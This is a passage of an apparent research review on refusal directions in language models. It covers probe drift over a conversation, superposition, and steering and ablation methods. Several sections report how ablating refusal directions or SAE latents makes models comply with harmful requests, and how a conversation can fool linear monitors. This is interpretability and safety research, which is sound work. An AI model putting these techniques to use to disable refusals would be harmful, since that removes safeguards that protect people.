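Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, held a direction fixed and changed the conversation that came before a question. They tested factuality and ethics, but not harm or refusal. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in, and fitted a linear probe that separates factual from non-factual answers. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, their measure is

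$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ the other one. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rank the false answers above the true ones.

In a simple test, the user declared an "opposite day" on which the model should give wrong answers. Within a few turns, the margins for both factuality and ethics became negative. This could happen if the probes had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which was true or ethical. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factuality probe on data that also included opposite-day examples.

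The new probe still failed in other conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it made claims about chakras and called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. The model's answers changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

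The results on general questions suggest that the conversation had moved particular statements to the other side of the direction, rather than reversing the direction itself. A monitor checked only on general questions would seem to work but would misclassify statements about the topic under discussion. Choosing another layer wouldn't have helped, because the results were similar at every layer where factuality could be read reliably. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

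The effect of steering could also reverse. Steering along the same direction pushed the model towards "yes" in an empty conversation but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. It still pushed the model towards "yes" after the conversation about consciousness.

Ethics is the closest of these concepts to harm, but the team tested it only on opposite day and without the improved probe. The evidence on harm and refusal directions shows smaller changes. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses alignment with a refusal direction to detect harmful requests. It flagged 93.0% of them when they were sent alone and 89.5% when they followed one harmless exchange on a related topic, which is a very mild test.

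*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* covers longer conversations in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Harm generally became easier to read in later turns and harder to read when the earlier turns were removed. Directions computed from the final turns worked best. A direction from single requests was less reliable, but it did not generally reverse as the factuality direction did. One likely reason is that later turns stated the harmful aim more openly. These models are also much smaller than Gemma 3 27B, and the conversations were designed to obtain harmful answers, not to make the model treat a harmful act as acceptable. Whether a conversation designed to make a harmful act seem acceptable could reverse a harm direction in a large model remains untested.

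### When studies disagree because they measured different places

Studies of the same model can reach different conclusions just because they use different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Maskey and colleagues used layer 11 because the average projections of refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones differed most there. Chua and colleagues favoured layers where the harm and refusal directions are far apart, and drew their main conclusions from layer 27. A claim that the refusal direction also tracks harm could therefore be true at layer 11 but not at layer 27.

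*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) tests each layer's direction by steering at that layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated one layer's direction at every layer. A direction that rotates with depth could pass the first test but fail the second.

To make results comparable, a study should state the layer and the total number of layers, the token, the chat template, and whether the direction was applied in the same place it was computed. It should also show results for every layer, because results from only the best layer don't show how quickly the effect declines around it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that further training can move the direction, particularly in deeper layers, so a study should also state the exact model version. It should describe the prompts too, since Joad and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of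 only 0.70 between directions from two sources of harmful and harmless prompts, at the same layer and token.

Sampling noise lowers cosines between layers, as it does between kinds of refusal. If directions estimated from independent samples of prompts have a cosine of 0.70 at a single layer and 0.60 across two equally noisy layers, the cosine without noise is about $0.60/0.70\approx 0.86$, so most of the apparent rotation comes from having too few prompts.

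## What else does the refusal direction carry?

Adding or ablating a refusal direction can change answers unrelated to refusal. The direction might overlap by chance with directions for other concepts, or the prompts used to find it might also differ in topic or style. Refusal might also share part of its mechanism with another behaviour, such as correcting a false belief. A better choice of direction could avoid side effects from the first two causes, but not from a shared mechanism.

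### Storing more concepts than dimensions

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition takes advantage of this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in very small networks, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes as

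$$x = Wf,\qquad f'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b).$$

The vector $f$ lists how strongly each concept is present, and the matrix $W$ compresses it into a shorter vector $x$. The network then estimates the original list from $x$, using ReLU to replace negative values with zero. Each column of $W$ is one concept's direction. The off-diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ measure interference, or how much one concept's presence changes the reading of another.

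One of these networks had only two dimensions for representing five concepts. When the concepts were often present, it stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. It stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have a cosine of $-0.81$. If one concept is present with strength 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 and the remaining two have readings of $-0.81$, so a threshold just above 0.31 removes every false reading. But if two non-neighbouring concepts are present together, each has a reading of only $1-0.81=0.19$, while the absent concept between them has a reading of $0.31+0.31=0.62$, so the network detects the wrong concept. Superposition works best for concepts that are usually absent because they seldom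 occur together, which makes this mistake rare.

Elhage and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. A direction can have the same problem, since moving a model's activations along it also changes the measured strength of every concept whose direction overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

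### How much interference would chance produce?

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, this is $1/64$, or 0.016. Adding a vector of length $\alpha$ along a refusal direction changes the projection onto another concept's direction by $\alpha$ times their cosine. For a push of 100,

$$100\cdot\tfrac{1}{64}\approx 1.6,\qquad 100\cdot 0.3=30 .$$

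A typical unrelated concept therefore moves by 1.6, while one with a cosine of 0.3 moves by 30. Chance is very unlikely to produce a cosine of 0.3, which is 19 times the typical size. Even among 100,000 random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.07, giving a shift of 7. So a large effect on one concept suggests that the model stores it close to refusal, or that the estimated direction mixes the two. These figures are only a baseline, because the pentagon shows that trained networks don't arrange directions at random. Many small shifts could still add up to a noticeable loss of ability.

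The same arithmetic applies to ablation, but the size of the change depends on the activation. If an activation's projection onto the refusal direction is 10, and a concept's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the refusal direction, ablation lowers the activation's projection onto the concept's direction by only 3.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the difference-in-means direction partly reflected topics and dates, which shows how an estimate can mix concepts. The direction raised the scores of refusal openings, but also of words such as "current" and "currently". These words dominated when the comparison was limited to recent events.

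### Truthfulness falls when refusal is removed

The clearest side effect of ablating a refusal direction is on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the difference-in-means direction with the direction from their own search:

| Model | No ablation | Difference-in-means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
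| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Ablating either direction lowered the score in all seven models, by an average of 5.6 points for the difference-in-means direction and 3.1 for the optimised one. The drop was smaller with the optimised direction, by between 0.3 points (Qwen 2.5 3B) and 4.6 points (Qwen 2.5 14B). The search for that direction penalised candidates whose ablation changed the model's replies to harmless instructions, so at least part of the loss from ablating the difference-in-means direction was avoidable.

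The rest could reflect a real link between refusing and correcting falsehoods. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and a good answer often has to reject what the question assumes. Wollschläger and colleagues note that, in earlier tests, ablating the difference-in-means direction had little effect on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, whereas chance overlap would probably affect different benchmarks in different models.

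The choice of prompts could also produce a consistent effect. The researchers used the same collection of harmful prompts for every model, and requests for disinformation are common in such collections, so each direction might partly represent misinformation as a topic. The search penalty wouldn't necessarily remove this, because it used everyday instructions that seldom involve popular myths. Adding corrections of myths to the penalised replies would be a good test. If the search still couldn't find a direction that removes refusal and preserves truthfulness, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger.

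*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) also reports a link between truthfulness and refusal, but in the opposite direction, since making models more accurate often weakened refusal. It attributes this to components that encode both refusal and hallucination (the invention of false facts). If one shared component supported both truthfulness and refusal, strengthening it should increase both. The two results may involve different abilities, because recalling more facts differs from rejecting a false assumption. The paper also reports that using an SAE to separate the features for refusal and hallucination preserved refusal during fine-tuning without increasing hallucination, so the overlap may be avoidable in practice.

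### Amplifying one refusal latent

An SAE should in principle reduce interference, because it is meant to give each concept its own latent. Each latent has a direction, and researchers can steer the model by raising the latent's value, which adds more of that direction to the activation.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried this on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. They listed fewer than 100 latents that were active while the model refused one harmful request, then amplified them to see which increased refusals of other requests. The table shows the effect of holding the best latent at a fixed value. Refusal rates are measured on the WildGuard benchmark, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school maths.

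| Measure | No steering | Latent held at 10 | Latent held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| MMLU accuracy | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65% | 60% | 54% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The steered model never refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal doesn't explain its lower accuracy. The researchers added back the part of the activation that the SAE had missed, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain it either. On MMLU, the steered model chose answer C far more often than any other. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off, with MMLU accuracy falling from 68% to 59%.

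O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying refusal features reduced performance, and they suggest that these features may be deeply entangled with general abilities. But amplifying a latent for Western philosophy could damage performance even more, so the losses seem to come from this kind of steering in general and are weak evidence of a special link between refusal and ability. TruthfulQA accuracy also fell, although refusal increased. If refusal and truthfulness shared a simple mechanism, accuracy should have risen, but the general damage could have hidden this effect.

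The pentagon suggests why holding a latent at a high value could be so harmful. A threshold of 0.31 filters out interference from concepts with strengths up to 1, but holding one concept at 10 makes its neighbours read 3.1, which passes the threshold. Holding it there at every token also removes the sparsity that superposition depends on, because the concept is never absent. This is a conjecture, since O'Brien and colleagues did not test what caused the losses.

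### Separate latents for harm and refusal

SAEs may still help work out what a direction contains. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) selected latents close to the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, then identified those that most influenced refusal for each of seven kinds of harm. Like Joad and colleagues, they found both shared and specific latents. All seven kinds of harm shared 7 latents in Gemma and 10 in Llama. The researchers treat these as refusal latents and the rest as harm latents.

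Suppressing the shared latents increased compliance more than suppressing the specific ones, even for the kind of harm the specific latents came from. Suppressing the harm latents reduced the refusal latents' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random sets with 100 times as many latents reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Yeo and colleagues conclude that harm latents act earlier and trigger the refusal latents.

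This agrees with the evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately, but interference could explain part of the result. All the selected latents lie close to the refusal direction, so they probably overlap with each other. Suppressing harm latents would then directly lower the readings of refusal latents, even if the model doesn't use the former to compute the latter. Random latents don't have this overlap, so they don't control for it. A better control would use latents that lie equally close to the refusal direction but are unrelated to harm.

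As a side effect, suppressing the selected latents made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, by about as much as ablating the single refusal direction did. Reasoning scores fell only slightly, except for Llama's score on one science benchmark.

### Latents that activate only when others are suppressed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched the same two models for sets of latents whose ablation turns refusals into compliance. They found 110 such latents in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, but 77 of Llama's and 1,656 of Gemma's were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter.

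Leaving the inactive latents out of the ablation reduced compliance on 861 harmful prompts from 70% to 43% in Llama and from 33% to 12% in Gemma, even though setting an inactive latent to zero should change nothing. The researchers infer that these latents are backups that switch on when the ablation removes the active ones. If so, a latent's activity during normal operation is a poor guide to whether it can support refusal, and experiments that ablate latents one at a time will miss the backups.

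The location of these latents in Llama complicates the researchers' explanation. After the active latents were ablated, 74% of the backups switched on at tokens of the chat template, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens the text. The marker comes before the request, so its activation can't contain information about the request. Latents that switch on there are responding to the ablation rather than detecting harm a second time. They might still affect refusal, because later tokens can attend to the marker. In Gemma, the backups were active at a wider range of tokens, which fits the explanation better.

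Amplifying the backup latents at the opening marker somewhat changed the replies to harmless requests. Gemma called meditation "potentially harmful" and refused to discuss it at higher values, and some of Llama's replies included the word "no". However, about 31% of the backups in Llama had descriptions that mentioned punctuation or programming syntax. Either the descriptions are poor or these latents also have other functions. If they have other functions, ablating them would have side effects too. Ablating the full sets of latents worsened the prediction of ordinary text slightly more than ablating the refusal direction did.

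### Two pushes with the same effect

Latents can also change in very different ways while the model's behaviour stays the same. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and pushed the activation at the last prompt token along either a probe direction or the direction of one SAE latent. This latent raises the scores of "As" and its variants, which usually open the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff").

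The probe direction and the latent's direction have a cosine similarity of 0.25, but pushing along either one made almost every reply open like a refusal. A push of length 1,500 along the probe direction did this for 97% of the questions, and a push of length 750 along the latent's direction did it for all of them. In both cases, only about 30% of the replies were actual refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Pushes of length up to 1,500 in random directions produced refusal openings in at most 40% of replies.

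The overlap between the probe direction and the latent's direction explains part of the probe's effect. The cosine between them is 0.25, so a push of 1,500 along the probe direction also moves the activation 375 units along the latent's direction. A push of 400 along the latent's direction alone changed the openings of 11 of the 30 replies. The probe direction also raises the scores of other refusal openings, such as "There", which accounts for at least some of the rest of its effect.

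The two changes affected the SAE's latents quite differently. Pushing along the probe direction also strengthened latents for hedging and formal language, whereas a large push along the latent's direction reduced the hedging latent to zero. This difference doesn't show that the model can reach a refusal by two internal routes, because Kazei added the vectors after the last layer, where the only remaining step is to choose the next token. No later layer could use the differences between the latents. This also explains why forcing the reply to begin with "As", without changing any activations, gave a similar refusal rate of 37%. Repeating the comparison at an earlier layer would show whether the two pushes still differ after later layers process them.

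The SAE's description is also incomplete. Its developers trained it on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and it accounted for only about half of the variance in the chat model's activations at this point.

### Do SAEs remove the interference?

The SAE for Phi-3 Mini has eight latents for every dimension of the activation, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, and some overlap. The SAE can filter out small overlaps when it encodes an activation, because it sets weak latents to zero. But steering with a latent adds its whole direction to the activation, so the overlaps affect the later layers.

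Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured the side effects of steering with 300 latents in each of four models. Duan steered with one latent at a time and counted how many latents in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the effect on the model's output. Simple statistics collected before steering predicted these side effects better than how often or how strongly each latent was normally active. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how much other latents' directions crowded the latent's own, as we would expect if overlap caused the side effects.

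The best predictor differed between models, and prediction was weaker in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method could select latents that disturbed fewer others on new text. Prediction still worked with an SAE four times as large, but the selection became less reliable, so a larger SAE doesn't solve the problem. Duan didn't study refusal latents in particular.

SAEs can therefore reduce interference when researchers read activations, but in steering they mostly move it from one mixed direction to the overlaps between many latents. The latents also depend on the training run. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their latents. To show that an SAE isolates refusal better than an ordinary direction, researchers would need to steer with a refusal latent and with an optimised direction, at strengths that change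 refusal equally, and compare what else changes.

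## When does steering along a fixed direction fail?

Besides having side effects, a steering vector may fail to produce the intended change. Adding $\alpha\hat r$ to every activation assumes that one direction suits every input and that the effect grows steadily with $\alpha$. Ablation assumes that zero is a neutral value, typical of requests the model has no reason to refuse. Each assumption can be false even if refusal is linear, so failed steering alone is not evidence of curved structure.

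### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave early evidence of this from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. For each set, they averaged the difference between activations for the answer that shows a behaviour and the answer that doesn't, then added multiples of the resulting vector to activations in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. In several sets, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the other on almost half of the questions.

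The answer format explains some of these failures. Steering often worked better towards one answer letter than the other, or towards "Yes" than "No", even though the options were balanced. A vector that only promoted the letter "A" would help on half the questions and hurt on the rest, so a failure rate near 50% suggests that the vector captured little of the behaviour. Datasets that steered badly in one model also tended to steer badly in the other (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests a problem with the data more than with the geometry of either model.

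Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict these failures, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets from the same collection. Steering moved about a third of the test questions the wrong way, and the share in individual sets ranged from 3% to 50%. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

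Steering along an average difference can fail when the individual differences point in different directions. Suppose the difference between the two answers is $(1,4,0)$ for three quarters of the questions and $(1,-4,0)$ for the rest. The average is $(1,2,0)$. Its dot product with the common difference is 9, but with the rare one it is $-7$, so adding the average pushes a quarter of the questions the wrong way. More data wouldn't change this average. Braun and colleagues repeatedly estimated the same vector from 200 to 500 training examples and found cosines above 0.99 between the estimates. Their main experiments used 250 examples, so sampling noise can't explain the failures there.

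Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), attributes the failures to behaviours whose representations are often nonlinear. That is possible, but the example above contains two linear directions that one average can't represent, and no curvature. Cosines and separation along a line can't distinguish between these explanations.

Refusal of plainly harmful requests should be relatively easy to steer, because harmful and harmless prompts separate almost perfectly in many models. In the 2026 study that also covered instructed refusals, Wang and colleagues counted steering as successful only if the reply changed as intended and remained coherent. By this standard, directions beyond the first added little control over safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

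But the method of extracting the direction mattered. Averaging the differences between harmful and harmless prompts worked in both Qwen and Llama, whereas PCA on the same differences worked only in Qwen. PCA first subtracts the average difference that the first method uses, and keeps only the variation around it. Steering therefore probably failed in Llama because PCA gave a poor estimate of the direction.

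Changing the surrounding prompt is a harder test. Tan and colleagues point out that any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range, so success on familiar prompts is weak evidence that one direction works everywhere. When they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the original and changed prompts. This is a practical problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

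### Between no effect and nonsense

Steering has no effect if the push is very small, and it makes the text incoherent if the push is very large. Large pushes fail partly because most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention part and MLP. In the three-number model, the harmless average $(4,4,1)$ has length 5.7, so its third number is 0.17 of the length. Adding 100 units along $(0.6,0.8,0)$ gives $(64,84,1)$, which has length 105.6, so the same third number is now only 0.01 of the length. After rescaling, a large enough push therefore shrinks whatever else the activation represents to almost nothing.

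This nonlinear effect comes from how the layers process activations, so it isn't evidence for or against the model encoding refusal along a line. It also makes the effect of a given steering strength depend on the layer, because activations grow longer with depth. A strength that is too large at an early layer may be too small at a late one.

The width of the usable range depends heavily on the quality of the vector. *Genesis Steering* (2026) built refusal vectors for Llama-3.1-8B from different selections of training examples and tested each on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. Two of these vectors came from the 128 lowest-ranked and the 128 highest-ranked examples on the same score:

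| Strength | Lowest-ranked: refused | Lowest-ranked: degenerate text | Highest-ranked: refused | Highest-ranked: degenerate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| 4 | 93% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| 6 | 99% | 0% | 79% | 2% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 99% | 37% |

Both vectors can make the model refuse almost everything, but by the time the second does so, more than a third of the replies have broken down. The model, layer and strengths were the same, so the difference must come from the examples, and the cause here is clearly a poorly estimated direction.

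Even when steered text stays coherent, the model may refuse too many harmless requests. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tried refusal steering at strengths of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, and chose 0.3 as the best defence against jailbreaks with an acceptable increase in over-refusal, about 10 percentage points on XSTest. Ablation can also fail when it removes too many directions. Wang and colleagues found that ablating three or five safety directions in Qwen2.5-3B began to make replies incoherent, which lowered the success rate.

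Scoring errors can distort the apparent effect of steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a phrase-matching refusal score with an independent judge on 160 replies at eight strengths. The two agreed on 78% of replies overall, but on only 60% at strength 10 and 50% at strength 20. At those two strengths, many replies were repetitive nonsense with no refusal phrase, so phrase matching counted them as non-refusals. Measured refusal could therefore rise and then fall as strength increases, which looks like evidence of a curved representation but may only reflect incoherent replies.

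### Zero is not a neutral value

In the three-number model, ablation overshoots the harmless average. It moves a typical harmful request by 10.6, more than twice the gap of 5 between the harmful and harmless averages. It also moves a typical harmless request away from the harmful ones by 5.6, which is more than the gap itself.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct this by measuring from the harmless average instead of from zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. With $r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$, their edit is

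$$h' = h-(\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r+(\hat r^\top\mu_{\text{harmless}})\,\hat r+\alpha r .$$

The first two terms perform ordinary ablation, the third restores the harmless level, and the last adds a chosen amount of refusal. Ablation turned the earlier request at $(6,9,2)$ into $(-0.48,0.36,2)$. Restoring the harmless level adds $5.6\,(0.6,0.8,0)$, which gives $(2.88,4.84,2)$, with a projection of 5.6. Setting $\alpha=1$ then gives $(5.88,8.84,2)$, with a projection of 10.6.

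Adding $r$ moves the harmless average to 10.6 but the harmful average to 15.6, so the result depends on the request's initial projection. The affine edit also removes this dependence by giving every request the same final projection for a given $\alpha$.

Marshall and colleagues tested ten models, including Llama 3 70B. The affine edit helped most clearly in a model built on RWKV v5, a recurrent network that processes text differently from the other models in this literature. Ordinary ablation made this model produce strings of random symbols, while the affine edit with $\alpha=0$ kept its text coherent. In Llama 3 8B, refusal depended less on the prompt with the affine edit than with addition.

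This failure comes from a wrong reference point. The corrected edit still uses one straight direction, so explaining the failure doesn't require several dimensions or curvature. The problem need not be severe in every model, because the position of zero varies. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from 13 models by ordinary ablation. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found that harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-7B project onto the refusal direction with opposite signs. Zero then lies between the two groups, so ablation moves harmless prompts towards the harmful ones.

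The correction is imperfect in Llama 3 8B, where harmful and harmless prompts behaved most alike at $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\alpha=1.5$ rather than at 0 and 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vectors may be flawed or that the edit may not fully erase refusal, though a more sophisticated linear erasure method didn't help. They also computed both averages at the last token of the prompt but edited every token, which could explain the mismatch if the harmless level is different at other tokens.

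### Steering some requests and not others

Adding even a perfect refusal vector to every request causes over-refusal, because it pushes the model to refuse harmless requests too. This would happen however the model represented refusal. Two repairs keep the same vector but vary its strength with the request.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, first check whether a request looks harmful. Their method, called CAST, uses a condition vector $c$ to detect harmful requests and a separate behaviour vector $v$ to cause refusal:

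$$h' = h+f(s)\,\alpha v,\qquad s=\cos(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h),$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ along $c$, and $f$ is 1 if $s$ is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. A search over the training data picks the layer, the threshold and which side of it should trigger steering.

The condition vector came from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and the same number of Alpaca instructions. On new prompts, CAST raised refusals of harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7% in a Qwen 1.5 model, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 2.2%. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. But the harmless test prompts also came from Alpaca, so the test didn't show how CAST affects other kinds of harmless requests.

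In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) replace the yes-or-no condition with a matrix $\Delta$ and compute $h'=h+\lambda\Delta h$. They choose $\Delta$ so that $\Delta h\approx 0$ for harmless requests and $\Delta h\approx r$ for harmful ones, where $r$ is a refusal vector. To meet the first requirement, they restrict $\Delta$ to the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions in which those activations have no component. Real activations have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so in practice the researchers use the directions in which the harmless activations have the smallest components.

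For example, suppose the first two numbers are always equal in harmless activations. Then $n=(1,-1,0)$ has a dot product of 0 with all of them but $-1$ with the harmful average $(7,8,1)$. The matrix $\Delta=-r n^\top$ therefore adds nothing to these harmless activations and adds $r$ to the harmful average. It would still change a harmless activation whose first two numbers differed, so it protects only harmless activations like those in the training data.

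Sheng and colleagues compared both methods with adding their refusal vector to everything. They measured the refusal of seven kinds of jailbreak, the share of safe XSTest questions that the model answered, and accuracy on GSM8K maths problems:

| Model and method | Jailbreaks refused | Safe questions answered | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
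| Vector added to everything | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Vector added to everything | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |

The researchers attribute CAST's complete failure on maths to its condition, which misclassified the problems as harmful requests. If so, the refusal vector worked as intended and the error was in the condition. A score of exactly 0% could also mean that they tuned CAST, the rival method, badly. *REACT* (2026), which adapts both methods to reasoning models, sets CAST's threshold so that it triggers on at most 5% of harmless development requests. This limit is useful only if later requests resemble the development requests.

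AlphaSteer's results suggest that one refusal vector can serve many kinds of harmful request, including jailbreaks, if its strength varies with the input. Because $\Delta$ is a linear map, these results don't require nonlinear structure. However, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that AlphaSteer gave a worse trade-off in three models than its own method, which uses a separate gate for each token. AlphaSteer's performance loss was especially large in Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost none. Each paper's results favour the method it introduces, so it is hard to say which is best.

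### Rotation instead of addition

If later layers rescale activations anyway, the angle of an activation matters more than its length. Vu and Nguyen therefore rotate activations within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, $b_1$, is a refusal direction. The other, $b_2$, is perpendicular to it and captures how the refusal direction varies between layers. If $h_P$ is the part of the activation within the plane, rotation to an angle $\theta$ gives

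$$h'=h-h_P+\lVert h_P\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1+\sin\theta\; b_2).$$

Suppose the plane consists of the first two numbers in the three-number model. For the request at $(6,9,2)$, the part in the plane has length 10.8. Rotating it to $0^\circ$, fully along the refusal direction, gives $(6.5,8.7,2)$, and rotating it to $180^\circ$ gives $(-6.5,-8.7,2)$. The third number and the total length stay the same at every angle, so rotation can't make the part in the plane far larger than the rest of the activation, as a large push can.

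Vu and Nguyen tested rotations in ten-degree steps on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In all six, one range of angles produced refusal and the opposite range produced compliance, although the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. At angles between the two ranges, some replies redirected the user to something harmless, or began reluctantly and then answered.

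Keeping the activations' length fixed did not always keep the text coherent. Two 3-billion-parameter models often produced nonsense when the researchers rotated every activation, and one of them sometimes refused English requests in Chinese. Rotating only activations with a positive projection onto the refusal direction largely solved this. Even then, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost accuracy on general benchmarks between $160^\circ$ and $280^\circ$. Vu and Nguyen attribute this loss to interference from other concepts in the rotation plane. They chose the plane by a heuristic, so if they are right, a better heuristic might avoid the loss. *Selective Steering* (2026) instead applies the rotation only at selected layers.

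A rotation needs two axes, so using a plane doesn't mean that refusal is two-dimensional. Adding a vector and rescaling the result is also a rotation, as Vu and Nguyen show, but through less than $180^\circ$ and in a plane that depends on the activation. Their method mainly makes the size of the change easier to control.

### Removing false refusals

The repairs so far aim to add refusals without affecting harmless requests. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead tried to remove false refusals, such as declining to explain how to "kill" the lights in a room. They computed a false-refusal vector $w$ by contrasting harmless prompts that the model refused with ordinary harmless prompts. Ablating $w$ in Llama 2 7B raised compliance on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, from 14.8% to 100%. But compliance with harmful requests also rose, from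 2.3% to 46.1%.

They then removed the part of $w$ that lies along the usual refusal direction $\hat v$:

$$w'=w-\lambda(\hat v^\top w)\,\hat v .$$

With $\lambda=1$, ablating $w'$ raised OR-Bench compliance to 65.6% and left compliance with harmful requests at 3.1%. A smaller $\lambda$ removes less of the overlap, which makes the model more willing to answer ambiguous requests.

This success doesn't show that false refusals have their own mechanism. Suppose the three-number model refuses whenever its second number exceeds 7.5. Refused harmful requests average $(7,8,1)$, refused harmless ones $(4,8,1)$ and answered harmless ones $(4,4,1)$. The false-refusal vector is then $(0,4,0)$. Ablating it sets the second number to 0, so the model answers everything. Removing its overlap with $(0.6,0.8,0)$ first leaves a vector along $(-0.8,0.6,0)$. Ablating that direction instead changes the harmful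 average to $(6.36,8.48,1)$, which the model still refuses, and the refused harmless average to $(5.28,7.04,1)$, which it answers. The edit stops only the false refusals, even though the second number controls both kinds, because the two refused groups differ in harm. That difference makes the edit raise the second number for harmful requests and lower it for refused harmless ones.

The improvement was smaller in other models and on other tests. OR-Bench compliance rose from 27.3% to 47.6% in Llama 3 8B and from 4.7% to 30.5% in Llama 2 70B, so both models still refused most of these harmless prompts. On OKTest, whose prompts were not used to build the vector, the change in the five models ranged from a 1-point loss to a 6-point gain. Part of what the vector captures therefore seems to be specific to OR-Bench. False refusals may also need several directions, as Maskey and colleagues' results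 for Llama suggest, in which case better data would have a limited effect.

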